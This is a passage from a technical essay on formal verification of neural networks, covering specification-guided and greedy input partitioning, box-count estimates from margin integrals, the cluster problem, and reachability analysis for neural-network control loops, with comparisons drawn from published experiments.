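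Nine free inputs is still a real increase from two, but the figure of 512 is little evidence that the guidance helped. It equals 2⁹, the number of boxes produced by halving each of the nine pixel ranges once. (Taken literally, "512 bisections" would produce 513 boxes, so the match is exact only if the phrase means 512 boxes.) If Algorithm 1 did halve each range once, it built a uniform grid and computed about twice as many bounds as it would have by starting with that grid.

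The partition may have been uneven, with some pixel ranges cut several times and others never cut. A uniform grid could then have needed far more boxes, since halving each of the nine pixel ranges twice already gives 4⁹ = 262,144. But the paper doesn't describe the partition's shape or compare it with a uniform grid, so the experiment cannot show an advantage for nine inputs, let alone for many.

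### A second comparison on the robot arm

In *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020) tested a modified loop on the same robot arm. The loop is meant to find the range of the outputs, so no specification guides the cuts. Instead, the program runs the network on 1,000 sample inputs and finds the smallest box containing the resulting outputs. It cuts an input box only if the output bound for that input box extends beyond the sampled box.

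With a tolerance of 0.01, this method took 397 boxes and 0.1423 seconds. A uniform grid took 16,384 boxes and 4.4254 seconds, about 41 times as many boxes and 31 times as long. Both methods returned the same output range, from −12.0258 to 1.1173 horizontally and from 2.8432 to 14.8902 vertically. Agreement to four decimal places suggests that they used the same bounding method, which would make this a fairer test of partitioning than either of the 2018 comparisons. The result is also decent indirect evidence for Algorithm 1, whose loop differs from this method's mainly in the test that decides whether to cut a box. But the experiment comes from the same group and covers only one network, with five hidden neurons.

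(If 397 counts final boxes, the guided run took 0.18 milliseconds per bound and the grid took 0.27. The near-perfect match in the random network's times may therefore be partly luck.)

No one appears to have independently rerun Algorithm 1 on the three original problems. The algorithm is still included in *IGNNV*, a MATLAB tool that Weiming Xiang, the paper's first author, is developing. According to the tool's description, guidance by the specification significantly improves scalability, but the description gives no measurements. Everett and colleagues reused the robot arm, but their baseline was the 2020 loop guided by simulations, so the independent follow-up concerns that version.

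### Lower cost and lower conservatism

With the caveats above, these results show that guided partitioning can reach a verdict with less work, not that it makes verification less conservative. For a given box, the output bound depends on the bounding method and not on the procedure that produced the box. Over the whole input set, partitioning guided by a specification can even give a looser result than a grid does.

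If the specification for the small example network from earlier forbids outputs of 3.5 and above, Algorithm 1 closes the first box and stops, having shown only that the outputs lie in [0, 3]. A 2 × 2 grid requires computing four bounds instead of one, and returns the exact range, [0, 2]. The three extra bounds are unnecessary for proving the specification, but they help someone who wants to know how large the output can get.

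The robot arm shows the same thing at a more realistic scale. Finding a tight output range took 397 boxes, while proving the specification took 15. The permitted rectangle extends between 1.8 and 2.1 units beyond the computed range on every side, so bounds that are one unit too wide would still prove the specification. Bounds that loose would be much less useful to an engineer who wanted to know how close the arm comes to a wall.

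The 2018 paper doesn't report the excess width for any of its experiments. A test of conservatism would have to fix the bounding method and the amount of computation, then measure how far each partitioning method's output set exceeds the true one. Everett and colleagues give every method two seconds, or 100 bound computations, and report the extra area as a fraction of the true area, which they estimate by dense sampling. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) compares guided and uniform partitions with equal numbers of boxes and finds that the guided error falls faster. The 2020 comparison fixes the tolerance and lets the amount of computation vary, so it finds a reduction in computation and no change in tightness. To test tightness, the 397-box partition would need to be compared with a grid of about 28 × 28 cells, which requires roughly the same number of bound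 computations if 397 counts final boxes.

However, excess area is arguably the wrong measure for Algorithm 1, because the algorithm deliberately leaves easy regions coarse. The share of properties proved within a fixed budget is a better measure. The two methods tied on this measure in the 2018 comparison, since each proved the two properties they had in common. Showing a difference between them would require a larger set of properties with a wide range of margins, and a time limit short enough for some proofs to fail.

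*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar test, although it compares programs for computing bounds rather than partitioning methods. Using the same input-splitting procedure, the paper's own program, Scepter, solved 33 of 36 problems in the Cersyve benchmark, and the existing library auto_LiRPA solved 32. The paper attributes the additional proofs in its splitting tests to Scepter's higher speed, which lets the procedure bound more boxes before time runs out. A partition that needs less computation could turn "uncertain" answers into proofs in the same way, but the 2018 experiments did not test this.

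## How many boxes a guided partition needs

The three experiments from 2018 are too few to show how the saving from guidance depends on the specification or the number of inputs. A calculation based on the margin gives a rough estimate of both effects. As inputs are added, the saving over a uniform grid can grow enormously, but the number of boxes a guided partition needs still grows exponentially.

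### From margins to a count

Let m(x) be the margin at input x, and let n be the number of free inputs. With interval propagation, the loop always closes a box if the box is narrower than m(x)/γ for at least one input x in it, where γ is the network's constant from the excess-width bound.

Suppose that the box around x is a cube with sides of about m(x)/γ. Its volume is (m(x)/γ)ⁿ, so the partition near x has about (γ/m(x))ⁿ boxes per unit of volume. Adding these up over the input set X gives

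guided boxes ≈ ∫ (γ/m(x))ⁿ dx, taken over X

A uniform grid has to use the width required by the smallest margin, m_min, everywhere:

grid boxes ≈ volume of X × (γ/m_min)ⁿ

Both formulas have the same exponent n, and guidance replaces the smallest margin, m_min, with the local one. Guidance can therefore reduce the estimated number of boxes by a factor of at most (m_max/m_min)ⁿ, where m_max is the largest margin. For the robot arm, the permitted rectangle is 16 units high, so no margin is above 8, and the computed output range shows that none is below 1.84. With two inputs, guidance alone should reduce the number of boxes by a factor of at most (8/1.84)², or about 19.

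The guided formula is a heuristic, because the loop can only halve boxes and rarely gets the ideal width. A proved upper bound allows for this. Suppose that X is a cube and the loop always cuts the longest side. Take any final box and let s be its shortest side. The box it was cut from had width 2s and was still open, so 2s was at least m(x)/γ for every x in it. The final box therefore has a volume of at least (m(x)/2γ)ⁿ for every x inside, and the integral of (2γ/m(x))ⁿ over the box is at least 1. Summing over all the final boxes shows that there are at most

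∫ (2γ/m(x))ⁿ dx

of them, provided that the loop makes at least one cut. This is 2ⁿ times the heuristic estimate.

The argument is an instance of continuous amortization, a technique that Burr (2013), in *Applications of Continuous Amortization to Bisection-based Root Isolation*, used to analyse programs that locate the roots of polynomials. The integrand acts as a charge for the work that may be needed near each point. Burr, Gao and Tsigaridas (2018), in *The Complexity of Subdivision for Diameter-Distance Tests*, proved a pair of bounds with the same structure as the two formulas above. They considered tests that close a region once its diameter is small compared with its distance from some problematic set V. If d(x, V) is the distance from x to V, and K is a constant of the test, the number of regions is at most

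∫ (2√n / (K d(x, V)))ⁿ dx

The non-adaptive version replaces d(x, V) with the smallest distance everywhere. Burr and colleagues showed that a common interval test for polynomials fits this framework. They did not consider neural networks, but the general theorem needs only a lower bound on the size of any box that fails the test, and m(x)/γ provides one.

The other simplification is using γ, which is a worst case. The small example network from earlier has γ = 6 and, when outputs of 2.05 and above are forbidden, a smallest margin of 0.05. The formulas predict about 53 guided boxes and 14,400 grid boxes, but the actual numbers were three and four. Interval propagation happens to give the exact maximum on the boxes that matter there, so the predicted 270-fold reduction doesn't occur. The formulas are more useful for showing how the number of boxes scales than for predicting a particular run.

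### A worked case

Let every input range over [−1, 1], let γ = 10, and let the margin be

m(x) = 0.1 + the largest |xᵢ|

The margin is 0.1 at the centre of the input set and rises steadily to 1.1 at the edge. The grid needs boxes of width 0.1/10 = 0.01, so it has 200 intervals per input and 200ⁿ boxes for n inputs.

For the guided count, note that the inputs whose largest |xᵢ| is at most r form a cube of volume (2r)ⁿ. The n-dimensional integral then reduces to an ordinary one:

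guided boxes ≈ n × 20ⁿ × ∫ rⁿ⁻¹/(r + 0.1)ⁿ dr, for r from 0 to 1

With n = 2 this equals 800 × (ln 11 − 10/11), or about 1,190. Larger values of n give:

| Inputs | Guided boxes | Grid boxes | Saving factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,190 | 40,000 | 34 |
| 3 | 25,800 | 8 million | 310 |
| 4 | 528,000 | 1.6 billion | 3,000 |
| 6 | 2.0 × 10⁸ | 6.4 × 10¹³ | 314,000 |
| 9 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 5.1 × 10²⁰ | 365 million |
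| 12 | 9.2 × 10¹⁵ | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 4.5 × 10¹¹ |

With nine inputs, guidance reduces the number of boxes by a factor of 365 million, but more than a trillion remain. Processing the 12-input partition at a million boxes per second would take about 290 years.

The guided partition is so large because even the safest inputs need boxes of width 0.11, not because of the low-margin region at the centre. If every input had the largest margin, 1.1, the integral would still be (20/1.1)ⁿ, or about 18.2ⁿ, which is 2.2 × 10¹¹ for nine inputs. The actual integral is always between 18.2ⁿ and 11 times that number. Guidance reduces the base of the exponential from 200 to about 18 but cannot reduce it further.

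A tighter bounding method reduces the base. Halving γ divides both counts by 2ⁿ, which is 4 for two inputs and 512 for nine, so the quality of the bounds matters more as the number of inputs grows.

We can also count the boxes for this case with actual halving, still assuming that a box closes only when the γ bound guarantees it. With two inputs, no box closes until the width is down to 1/16. The loop then closes 768 boxes at that width, 880 at 1/32, 540 at 1/64 and 144 at 1/128. The total is 2,332, about twice the integral and half the proved upper bound. With nine inputs, the total is 7.3 × 10¹³, 52 times the integral. A machine that bounded a million boxes per second would need more than four years to process these and the boxes that were later cut. Halving also makes the grid larger, since it needs 256 intervals per input. The saving factors become 28 for two inputs and about 65 million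 for nine.

### When guidance saves little

Guidance helps in the worked case because the margin is small only near one point. If the margin were 0.1 everywhere, the integral would equal the grid formula, and a guided partition would need as many boxes as a uniform grid. This happens with the earlier network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), where outputs of 0.001 and above are forbidden. Its margin is 0.001 at every input, and the 1,024 boxes in its proof form a uniform grid.

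In an intermediate case, the margin is small along a whole surface. An example is 0.1 + |x₁|, which depends on only one input and is smallest wherever x₁ = 0. The table compares the number of boxes a guided partition needs for the three shapes of margin, with γ = 10 throughout. In the middle column, the smallest margin is lowered to 0.001.

| Where the margin is smallest | 2 inputs, smallest margin 0.1 | 2 inputs, smallest margin 0.001 | 9 inputs, smallest margin 0.1 |
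|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere (same as the grid) | 40,000 | 400 million | 5.1 × 10²⁰ |
| On the surface x₁ = 0 | 3,640 | 400,000 | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| At the centre only | 1,190 | 4,730 | 1.4 × 10¹² |

With nine inputs, spreading the low margin over a surface lowers the reduction in boxes from a factor of 365 million to a factor of 80. In general, if the margin is small on a surface of dimension k and grows linearly away from it, the number of guided boxes grows like (1/m_min)ᵏ as the smallest margin shrinks. For a single point, k is 0 and the growth is logarithmic, so the count in the bottom row only quadruples when the smallest margin falls by a factor of 100.

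Low margins along a surface are probably common in practice, because whenever the output barely depends on some of the inputs, a low margin extends across their whole range. The estimate assumes cubic boxes, though, and here a partition that cut only x₁ would need far fewer boxes.

### Could a cleverer partition do better?

The calculation so far gives an upper bound and an estimate, but it doesn't rule out a method that needs far fewer boxes. A result from optimisation does, for methods with limited access to the function. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, studied programs that look for the maximum of a function f. Such a program can evaluate f at points of its choice, and it knows a constant L that limits how steep f can be. It has to return a point whose value is within ε of the maximum,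 together with a guarantee that this is so. They proved that, up to constants and a logarithmic factor, the best possible number of evaluations is

∫ dx/(max f − f(x) + ε)ⁿ

This is the margin integral in another form. If a specification forbids outputs of max f + ε and above, the margin at x is max f − f(x) + ε. The factor γⁿ corresponds to Lⁿ, which their constants include. Pierre Hansen and colleagues had proved the upper bound for functions of one input in 1991, and wrote that extending their results to several inputs "appears to be difficult".

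The program that attains the upper bound, c.DOO, works much like the Moore–Skelboe algorithm but looks for a maximum. It bounds f on each cell by evaluating f at the centre and adding the most f could rise within the cell.

Guaranteeing a maximum can take many more evaluations than finding one, as constant functions show. Any point maximises a constant function, so a program finds a maximum with one evaluation. To guarantee that it is the maximum, the program has to rule out a narrow bump between the points it has tried, which takes about (L/ε)ⁿ evaluations, as many as a grid. The same difficulty arises in verifying a network with a constant margin.

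For a neural network with a fixed number of inputs, the theorem determines how the number of evaluations grows as ε shrinks. It does not determine how many boxes a nine-input problem needs, because its constants contain factors such as 128ⁿ, which is about 9 × 10¹⁸ for nine inputs. The lower bound also requires L to be larger than the true steepest slope. Bachoc and colleagues give an example in which L is exact and two evaluations are enough, although the integral grows like 1/εⁿ⁻¹.

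The lower bound covers only programs that use no information about f beyond its values and L. A verifier can use the network's weights to compute much tighter bounds on particular boxes, as interval propagation did in the three-box proof. The theorem is most relevant to verifiers that rely on Lipschitz constants. *ReachLipBnB* (2022) applies branch and bound with such constants to neural networks and is intended for large input sets with few dimensions.

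### The cluster problem

Branch and bound can spend much of its time on tiny boxes around the minimum. Researchers in global optimisation call this the cluster problem, which Du and Kearfott first analysed in 1994. The problem's severity depends on how quickly the error of the bounds shrinks with the width of the box. A bounding method has convergence order β if its error on a box of width w is at most Kwᵝ for some constant K. Interval propagation has order 1, with K = γ.

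Wechsung, Schaber and Barton (2013), in *The cluster problem revisited*, counted the boxes needed around a smooth minimum, where the function rises with the square of the distance. If ε is the required accuracy and λ is the smallest curvature at the minimum, the points whose values are within ε of the minimum lie inside a ball of radius √(2ε/λ). In the worst case, the boxes covering that region need a width of (ε/K)^(1/β), where β is the order of the bounding method and K is the constant in its error bound. For a method of order 1, this width is proportional to ε, so the ball is about 1/√ε boxes across and contains on the order of (1/ε)^(n/2) boxes in n dimensions. For a method of order 2, the ball's radius and the box width are both proportional to √ε, so the number of boxes doesn't depend on ε.

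The same thing happens in verification, with the smallest margin in the role of ε. Replace the worked margin by 0.1 plus the square of the largest |xᵢ|. With two inputs and γ = 10, the estimate is 3,640 boxes, and it rises to 400,000 if the smallest margin falls from 0.1 to 0.001. Now suppose that a better bounding method has an error of 10w². A box near x then closes at a width of about √(m(x)/10), and the margin integral becomes

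∫ (10/m(x))^(n/2) dx

Halving the exponent brings the two estimates down to 96 and 276. The count still rises a little because the loop passes through more sizes of box on its way to the smallest. This agrees with *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (2020), which gives a total cost proportional to log(1/ε) for methods of order 2. With nine inputs and a smallest margin of 0.1, the estimate falls from 2.4 × 10¹⁴ boxes to about 53 million. (This version of the integral is more heuristic than the first. It assumes that the margin doesn't change much across a box, which is reasonable near a smooth minimum but can fail where the margin falls steeply.)

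Order 2 doesn't guarantee a manageable count either. Wechsung and colleagues found that the constant K decides how the number of boxes around the minimum grows with n:

- If K is at most λ/8, one box is enough.
- If K is between λ/8 and λ/4, their bound is 1 + 2n boxes.
- If K is above 9λ/4, the bound grows exponentially with n.

These figures assume that the minimum is at the centre of a box. If it is at a corner, as it is when the loop halves the input region in the worked example, 2ⁿ boxes touch it.

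It is unclear how much of this carries over to ReLU networks, because methods of order 2 typically require a function whose slope changes smoothly, and a ReLU network has kinks. At an unstable neuron, the gap between the ReLU and its upper line is proportional to the width of the neuron's interval, so a linear relaxation has order 1 on boxes that cross a kink. The relaxation is exact on boxes with no unstable neurons. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, linear bounds can approximate the curve with an error proportional to w², and relaxations like CROWN can reach order 2.

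ReLU networks, however, may suffer less from clustering. *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization* (Kannan and Barton, 2017) cites an analysis by Wechsung showing that order 1 can be enough when the minimum is at a kink. If the specification consists of linear inequalities, the margin of a ReLU network is piecewise linear. An isolated minimum must then be at a kink or on the edge of the input set, and the margin rises at least linearly around it, as in the original worked case. But a large network can have so many small linear pieces that its margin looks smooth at every box size the loop reaches, and clustering would then be as bad as for a smooth function.

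## Partitioning for tight output sets and for control loops

The counts above all assume a specification, because a margin is a distance to an unsafe set. Some tasks don't come with an unsafe set. For example, an engineer may want to know how far a robot arm can reach before deciding where to put a wall. Or a network may steer a vehicle, in which case the states the vehicle can reach after one step become the input set for the next. Both tasks need an output set with as little excess as possible, and without a margin the program needs another rule for choosing which boxes to cut.

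### Guidance from sampled outputs

Simulation-guided bisection, the 2020 method that Xiang and colleagues tried on the robot arm, bases that rule on the box around the sampled outputs. Any box that encloses all the outputs must contain this sampled box, so bisecting an input box whose output bound lies inside the sampled box cannot shrink the final output bound. The program bisects only the other input boxes, down to a tolerance ε.

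The method is essentially Algorithm 1 with the sampled box as the set of permitted outputs, but this "specification" is usually false because random samples rarely hit the most extreme outputs. On the unit square, the outputs of the example network y = |x₁ − x₂| + x₁ fill [0, 2]. If the samples include the corners (0, 0) and (1, 0), the sampled range is also [0, 2], and interval propagation confirms it with the same three boxes as in the earlier proof. If the samples only reach from 0.05 to 1.9, the output bounds for the boxes containing those two corners extend beyond the sampled range however small the boxes are, so the loop keeps splitting the boxes around both corners until it reaches the tolerance.

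The method loses no accuracy compared with a grid of equally small boxes. The boxes it leaves coarse have bounds inside the sampled box, and it splits the others down to the cells of the grid. This explains why the guided run on the robot arm matched the full grid to four decimal places.

(Anyone implementing the printed pseudocode should check how it stops. It ends the whole run at the first box that has reached the tolerance and still sticks out. This is fine if the program takes the oldest box first, since all the other open boxes are then about as small. Taking the newest first can leave large boxes uncut. The pseudocode also removes that last box from the list without adding its bound to the result, which could then miss real outputs.)

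### Cutting the box that sticks out furthest

The order in which boxes are visited did not affect how much computation a complete proof needed. It matters here if the program has a time limit, because the program returns its current result when time runs out. Everett, Habibi and How (2020) changed the order and kept most of the rest of the method. Their greedy version always cuts the box whose output bound extends furthest beyond the sampled outputs.

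Suppose the sampled range in the example is [0, 1.9]. After the first cut, the left half of the square has the bound [0, 2] and the right half has [0.5, 2.5]. Cutting the left half leaves the reported range at [0, 2.5], whatever the new bounds are. The greedy rule cuts the right half instead, which shrinks the reported range to [0, 2], the exact range.

The greedy version can also tighten output sets of different shapes. For lower bounds, it measures only the distance below the samples. For a box, it measures the distance on all sides, and for a convex hull, the distance from the hull of the samples. Simulation-guided bisection always uses a box.

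A further variant is meant to save bound computations in the middle of the input set. It starts at the sampled input whose output is closest to the centre of the sampled box and grows an input box around it while the output bound stays inside the sampled box. It then divides the remaining inputs into rectangles and runs the greedy loop on those. The benefit seems small. On a random network with two inputs and 50 hidden neurons, both versions came within 1.8% of the true area in two seconds, the greedy one with 280 boxes and the variant with 275. Everett and colleagues described the division into rectangles only for two inputs.

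### How much the error falls

On the robot arm, Everett and colleagues gave each method two seconds to enclose the arm's positions in a convex hull. Greedy partitioning with CROWN had 96% less error than simulation-guided bisection with interval propagation. Changing only the partitioning reduced the error by 80%, a factor of 5, and switching to CROWN reduced it by another factor of 5. Some of the improvement from partitioning probably arose because the greedy method chose splits to tighten the convex hull, while the older method chose them to shrink a box.

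On a ReLU version of the same arm, greedy partitioning with CROWN matched the older combination's accuracy with about a fifth of the computation, a smaller gain than the 25-fold reduction in error.

Everett and colleagues also compared the methods on random networks, with a budget of 100 bound computations, which is enough for 49 cuts and 50 final boxes. These are the average errors over ten networks of each kind, with CROWN as the bounding method:

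| Network | Output shape | No cuts | Simulation-guided | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, 100 hidden neurons, 2 outputs | Lower bounds | 0.215 | 0.00134 | 0.00349 |
| 2 inputs, 100 hidden neurons, 2 outputs | Box | 3.29 | 0.0123 | 0.0532 |
| 2 inputs, 100 hidden neurons, 2 outputs | Convex hull | 1.55 | 0.109 | 0.0665 |
| 2 inputs, many hidden layers | Lower bounds | 0.896 | 0.000161 | 0.0000540 |
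| 2 inputs, many hidden layers | Box | 242,000 | 0.203 | 0.118 |
| 2 inputs, many hidden layers | Convex hull | 574 | 0.191 | 0.165 |
| 4 inputs, 100 hidden neurons, 10 outputs | Lower bounds | 4.51 | 0.560 | 0.500 |
| 4 inputs, 100 hidden neurons, 10 outputs | Box | 4.01 × 10⁹ | 817 | 552 |

Greedy partitioning is not always more accurate than simulation-guided bisection. On the small network, it left 2.6 times as much error for lower bounds and 4.3 times as much for a box. It also did worse with Fast-Lin, another linear relaxation, but not with interval propagation. The paper doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that a bound can extend past the sampled outputs because the samples missed a real extreme. Splitting the input box that produced the bound then gains little, but the greedy rule may keep selecting it.

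Partitioning helped CROWN, the better bounding method, more than it helped interval propagation. For lower bounds on the small network, greedy cuts reduced CROWN's error by a factor of 62 and interval propagation's by a factor of 9. On the deep networks, the factors were about 17,000 and 5.5. Semidefinite programming is a much more computationally intensive bounding method, but on the whole input set it left an error of 0.120 for the small network's lower bounds, 34 times that of CROWN with greedy cuts.

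The gain is much smaller with four inputs. Greedy cuts reduced the lower-bound error by a factor of 9, compared with 62 for two inputs. Simulation-guided cuts reduced it by a factor of 8 with four inputs and 160 with two. Roughly this drop is expected from the number of boxes, since 50 boxes allow about seven intervals per input with two inputs but fewer than three with four. But the four-input networks also have ten outputs instead of two, and the same 49 cuts have to serve all ten, even though each output can have its minimum in a different place. A test with four inputs and two outputs would separate the effect of more inputs from that of more outputs.

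The box errors for the ten-output networks look worse than they are. If they measure extra volume in ten dimensions, an error of 4.01 × 10⁹ means each side of the box is about 9 times as long as it should be, and an error of 552 means each side is just under twice as long.

Tighter bounds can also change what a robot does. In a simulated collision-avoidance task, an agent scored each of 11 possible actions by the lowest value a network could give it when another agent's position was uncertain by half a metre. Without cuts, CROWN's lower bounds were too pessimistic, and the agent took 9 seconds to reach its goal. With greedy cuts chosen to tighten only the lower bounds, it took 7 seconds and still avoided the other agent. Everett and colleagues illustrate this with a single encounter, so the 22% improvement is weak evidence of the average gain.

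### How conservatism builds up in a control loop

A network that controls a system takes the system's state, such as its position and speed, as input and returns a command. The system moves, and the network receives the new state. To verify this loop, a program computes an enclosure of the states reachable after one step, uses it as the input set for the next step, and checks whether each enclosure overlaps an obstacle.

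Any excess in one enclosure consists of states the system cannot reach. The next step propagates these states along with the reachable ones and adds more excess. This accumulation is called the wrapping effect. The rotated square from earlier is a simple example, with each 45-degree turn as one time step.

Analysing the network and the system separately adds further over-approximation. The network's output bound gives a range of commands, and the program must combine every state with every command in that range. For a car, this would include braking hard on an empty road and accelerating towards a vehicle just ahead, even if the network never does either.

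Xiang and colleagues extended simulation-guided bisection to control loops. At each step, their program computes an enclosure of the network's commands and passes it to CORA, an existing tool that encloses the motion of the system. They tested it on a cruise controller with five inputs and two layers of 20 neurons, which issues a command every 0.2 seconds. The car ahead brakes, and the specification requires a gap of at least 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. The program proved that the controller meets this requirement for the first five seconds. The gap starts at 83 or more while the specification requires at most about 52, so the proof could tolerate fairly loose enclosures. The paper doesn't compare the method with a uniform grid on this problem.

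Everett measured the cost of the separate analysis on a double integrator, a standard test system with a position and a velocity, where the network chooses the acceleration:

| Method | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Separate analysis, CROWN | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
| Separate analysis, simulation-guided bisection | 0.888 s | 70,218 |
| Joint analysis, Reach-LP | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Joint analysis, Reach-LP with 16 boxes | 0.263 s | 34 |
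| Joint analysis, Reach-SDP | 42.57 s | 207 |
| Joint analysis, Reach-SDP with 16 boxes | 670.26 s | 12 |

Reach-LP keeps the linear relations between the state and the command when it computes the next state, while Reach-SDP uses semidefinite programming. Simulation-guided cuts alone reduced the error by a factor of 9, but the result was still useless. Reach-LP's joint analysis was 400 times more accurate than separate analysis with CROWN and took slightly less time. Partitioning gave a tight answer only when added to joint analysis, where 16 boxes reduced the error of Reach-LP by another factor of 47.

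### Deciding when and where to cut

A partition of the initial states has to be fine enough for the whole run. If the enclosures stay small for the first few seconds and then grow, most of the early computation on small boxes is wasted. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, let the program cut boxes during the run. The user sets a maximum width for each state variable, and the program measures every box relative to those limits. At each control step, it treats a box as follows:

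1. Follow the box through a fraction γ of the step, and divide its new width by its old width to get a growth factor C.
2. Estimate its width at the end of the step as C^(1/γ) times its width at the start.
3. If the estimate is within the limit, complete the step.
4. Otherwise, go back to the start of the step, halve the box in every one of its n state variables, and repeat the procedure on the 2ⁿ smaller boxes.

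Suppose γ = 0.1 and a box starts at 90% of the maximum width. If it grows by 2% in the first tenth of the step, the program predicts growth by a factor of 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22 over the whole step. The box would end about 10% over the limit, so the program cuts it. If a box of the same size elsewhere were shrinking, the program would not cut it. A maximum depth keeps the number of boxes finite.

The user can also limit how often the program computes new bounds on the network, which is usually the step that takes the most computation. CROWN's two linear functions for a box remain valid on every smaller box inside it, and they give a narrower range there. With four state variables, two levels of cuts can produce 256 boxes, but the program can compute bounds on only the 16 first-level boxes and reuse those bounds on the smaller boxes inside them.

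A theorem in the paper shows what each kind of refinement can achieve. For a network applied continuously, the error after time t is at most

e^(ct) × E₀ + (e^(ct) − 1)/c × (a × E_N + b × E_D)

Here E₀ is the error from the width of the initial box, E_N is the error of the network's bounds, and E_D is the error from the range of outside disturbances. The constants a and b measure how strongly the system responds to commands and disturbances, and c is the rate at which the enclosure grows. Smaller boxes reduce E₀, and new network bounds reduce E_N. After four seconds, the factor on E₀ is 7.4 if c is 0.5 per second and 0.14 if c is −0.5. When c is negative, the error from the initial box shrinks toward zero without any cuts.

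On a simulated vehicle with four state variables, the adaptive method improved modestly on a fixed partition of the initial set. With new network bounds at the first level only, it took 14% less time and returned a final enclosure with 15% less volume. With new bounds at both levels, it took 22% less time and the enclosure had 2% less volume. A looser width limit saved more time there, but the enclosure became larger than with the fixed partition.

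Harapanahalli and colleagues found larger gains on the double integrator, where they measured the area of the final enclosure. Each method ran with a coarse setting and a fine one:

| Method | Coarse setting | Fine setting |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction-guided | 0.079 s, area 0.10 | 0.833 s, area 0.0075 |
| Same bounds, fixed uniform partition | 0.259 s, area 0.15 | 1.466 s, area 0.0090 |
| Reach-LP, uniform partition | 0.212 s, area 0.15 | 3.149 s, area 0.010 |
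| Reach-LP, greedy partition | 0.913 s, area 0.53 | 2.164 s, area 0.088 |

Greedy partitioning did badly here. At the coarse setting, it was slower than the uniform partition and its enclosures covered more than three times the area. At the fine setting, it took about a third less time, but its enclosures covered nearly nine times the area. The measure may be partly responsible, because the greedy rule is designed to shrink the outline around all the enclosures and leaves the middle coarse, while the table reports the area the enclosures cover.

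### An error that more cuts cannot remove

A program can also work backwards from an obstacle to find all the states from which the system would hit it. It first encloses every state that could reach the obstacle with some permitted command. It then bounds the network's output on that enclosure and keeps only the states where a command within the bounds leads to a collision. Splitting the enclosure into boxes tightens these bounds.

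Over several steps, this partitioning leaves some bounds loose because it cuts only the current enclosure. Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022), in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*, trace the looseness to the steps the program has already analysed. To find the states two steps before a collision, the program also needs bounds on the network one step before. The system could pass through any part of the enclosure already computed for that step, so the bounds have to hold over all of it.

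To fix this, they also divide the obstacle. Smaller pieces have smaller enclosures at every step, which keeps all the bounds tighter. They tested this on the double integrator over five steps. The error had stopped falling with an undivided obstacle and 144 boxes at each step, but it was close to zero with the obstacle in 16 pieces and 9 boxes for each. Both setups use 144 boxes per step and, by the paper's formula, solve the same 2,880 linear programs. Dividing only the obstacle worked worst, because the enclosures for each piece were still large.

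### Refining only the steps that meet an obstacle

A program can also reduce the wrapping effect without cutting the input set. In a symbolic step, it treats several steps as one long computation and bounds the final state directly in terms of an earlier one. This avoids the excess from enclosing the states at each step in between, but the computation required rises quickly with the number of steps.

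In *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober and How (2024) use the specification to decide where this extra computation is worthwhile. Their algorithm, CARV, follows the same principle as the specification-guided loop, that excess is harmless unless it touches something unsafe, but it refines over time instead of partitioning the input set. CARV takes fast single steps until an enclosure meets an obstacle. It then recomputes that enclosure with a symbolic step from an earlier one, going back at most k_max steps. If the overlap remains, CARV can go back to the initial set and rebuild the sequence with symbolic steps of length k_max. If that also fails, it reports that it could not verify safety, which doesn't prove that a collision is possible.

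The main test is a simulated ground robot that has to pass two round obstacles in 52 steps. Its state consists of two coordinates and a heading. The results were:

| Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CARV, k_max = 10 | 9.32 s | Safe |
| Uniform partition, 6 × 6 × 18 boxes | 540 s | Safe |
| Symbolic step every 10 steps | 9.71 s | Not verified |
| Symbolic steps from the start throughout | Out of memory after 390 s | None |

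CARV took 9.32 seconds according to the paper's text and results table, although one figure caption gives 13. It needed only single steps until step 35, when an enclosure touched the second obstacle. The fixed schedule of symbolic steps took about as long as CARV, but two of its enclosures still touched an obstacle. The uniform partition has 648 boxes, so it needed 33,696 enclosures over 52 steps and used all 32 GB of the computer's memory.

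The 58-fold difference in time is relative to a uniform 6 × 6 × 18 grid, which Rober and How found by trial and error. They did not test a guided partition because such methods can take many iterations to converge, so the experiment doesn't show whether CARV would beat a partition that cuts only the boxes whose enclosures meet an obstacle. A program could also combine the two methods by cutting the initial set whenever the enclosures from symbolic steps still meet an obstacle.

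CARV was not very sensitive to its one setting, k_max. It proved the robot safe at every tested value from 8 to 24 and failed at 6 and 7. The fixed schedule succeeded only at 8. Rober and How suspect that if CARV works at one value, it works at every larger one, but they haven't proved it.

They also enlarged both obstacles to see how much room each method needed. The same uniform partition still worked when the radii grew by 0.11. CARV worked with increases of 0.20 at k_max = 10 and 0.29 at k_max = 24, the latter close to the limit of 0.33 for any method that encloses the states in axis-aligned boxes.

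## Choosing which input to cut

Every bisection requires choosing a box and one of its inputs to cut. With only two inputs, a poor choice of input adds little work. For example, cutting x₂ first in the earlier three-box proof adds one box. A poor choice can add much more work when there are more inputs, especially if most of them hardly affect the output.

To see this, give the example network eight more inputs, each ranging over [0, 1] with a weight of 0.001:

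y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ + 0.001 × (x₃ + x₄ + … + x₁₀)

The eight weak inputs add at most 0.008, so the network is still safe if the specification forbids outputs of 2.05 and above. Cutting x₁ and then x₂ still proves this with three boxes. But a loop that always cuts the widest interval starts with a ten-way tie, and the number of boxes depends on how it breaks ties:

| Order of cuts | Final boxes | Bounds computed |
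|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 3 | 5 |
| The eight weak inputs, then x₁, then x₂ | 768 | 1,535 |
| The eight weak inputs, then x₂, then x₁ | 1,024 | 2,047 |
| Uniform grid with two intervals per input | 1,024 | 1,024 |

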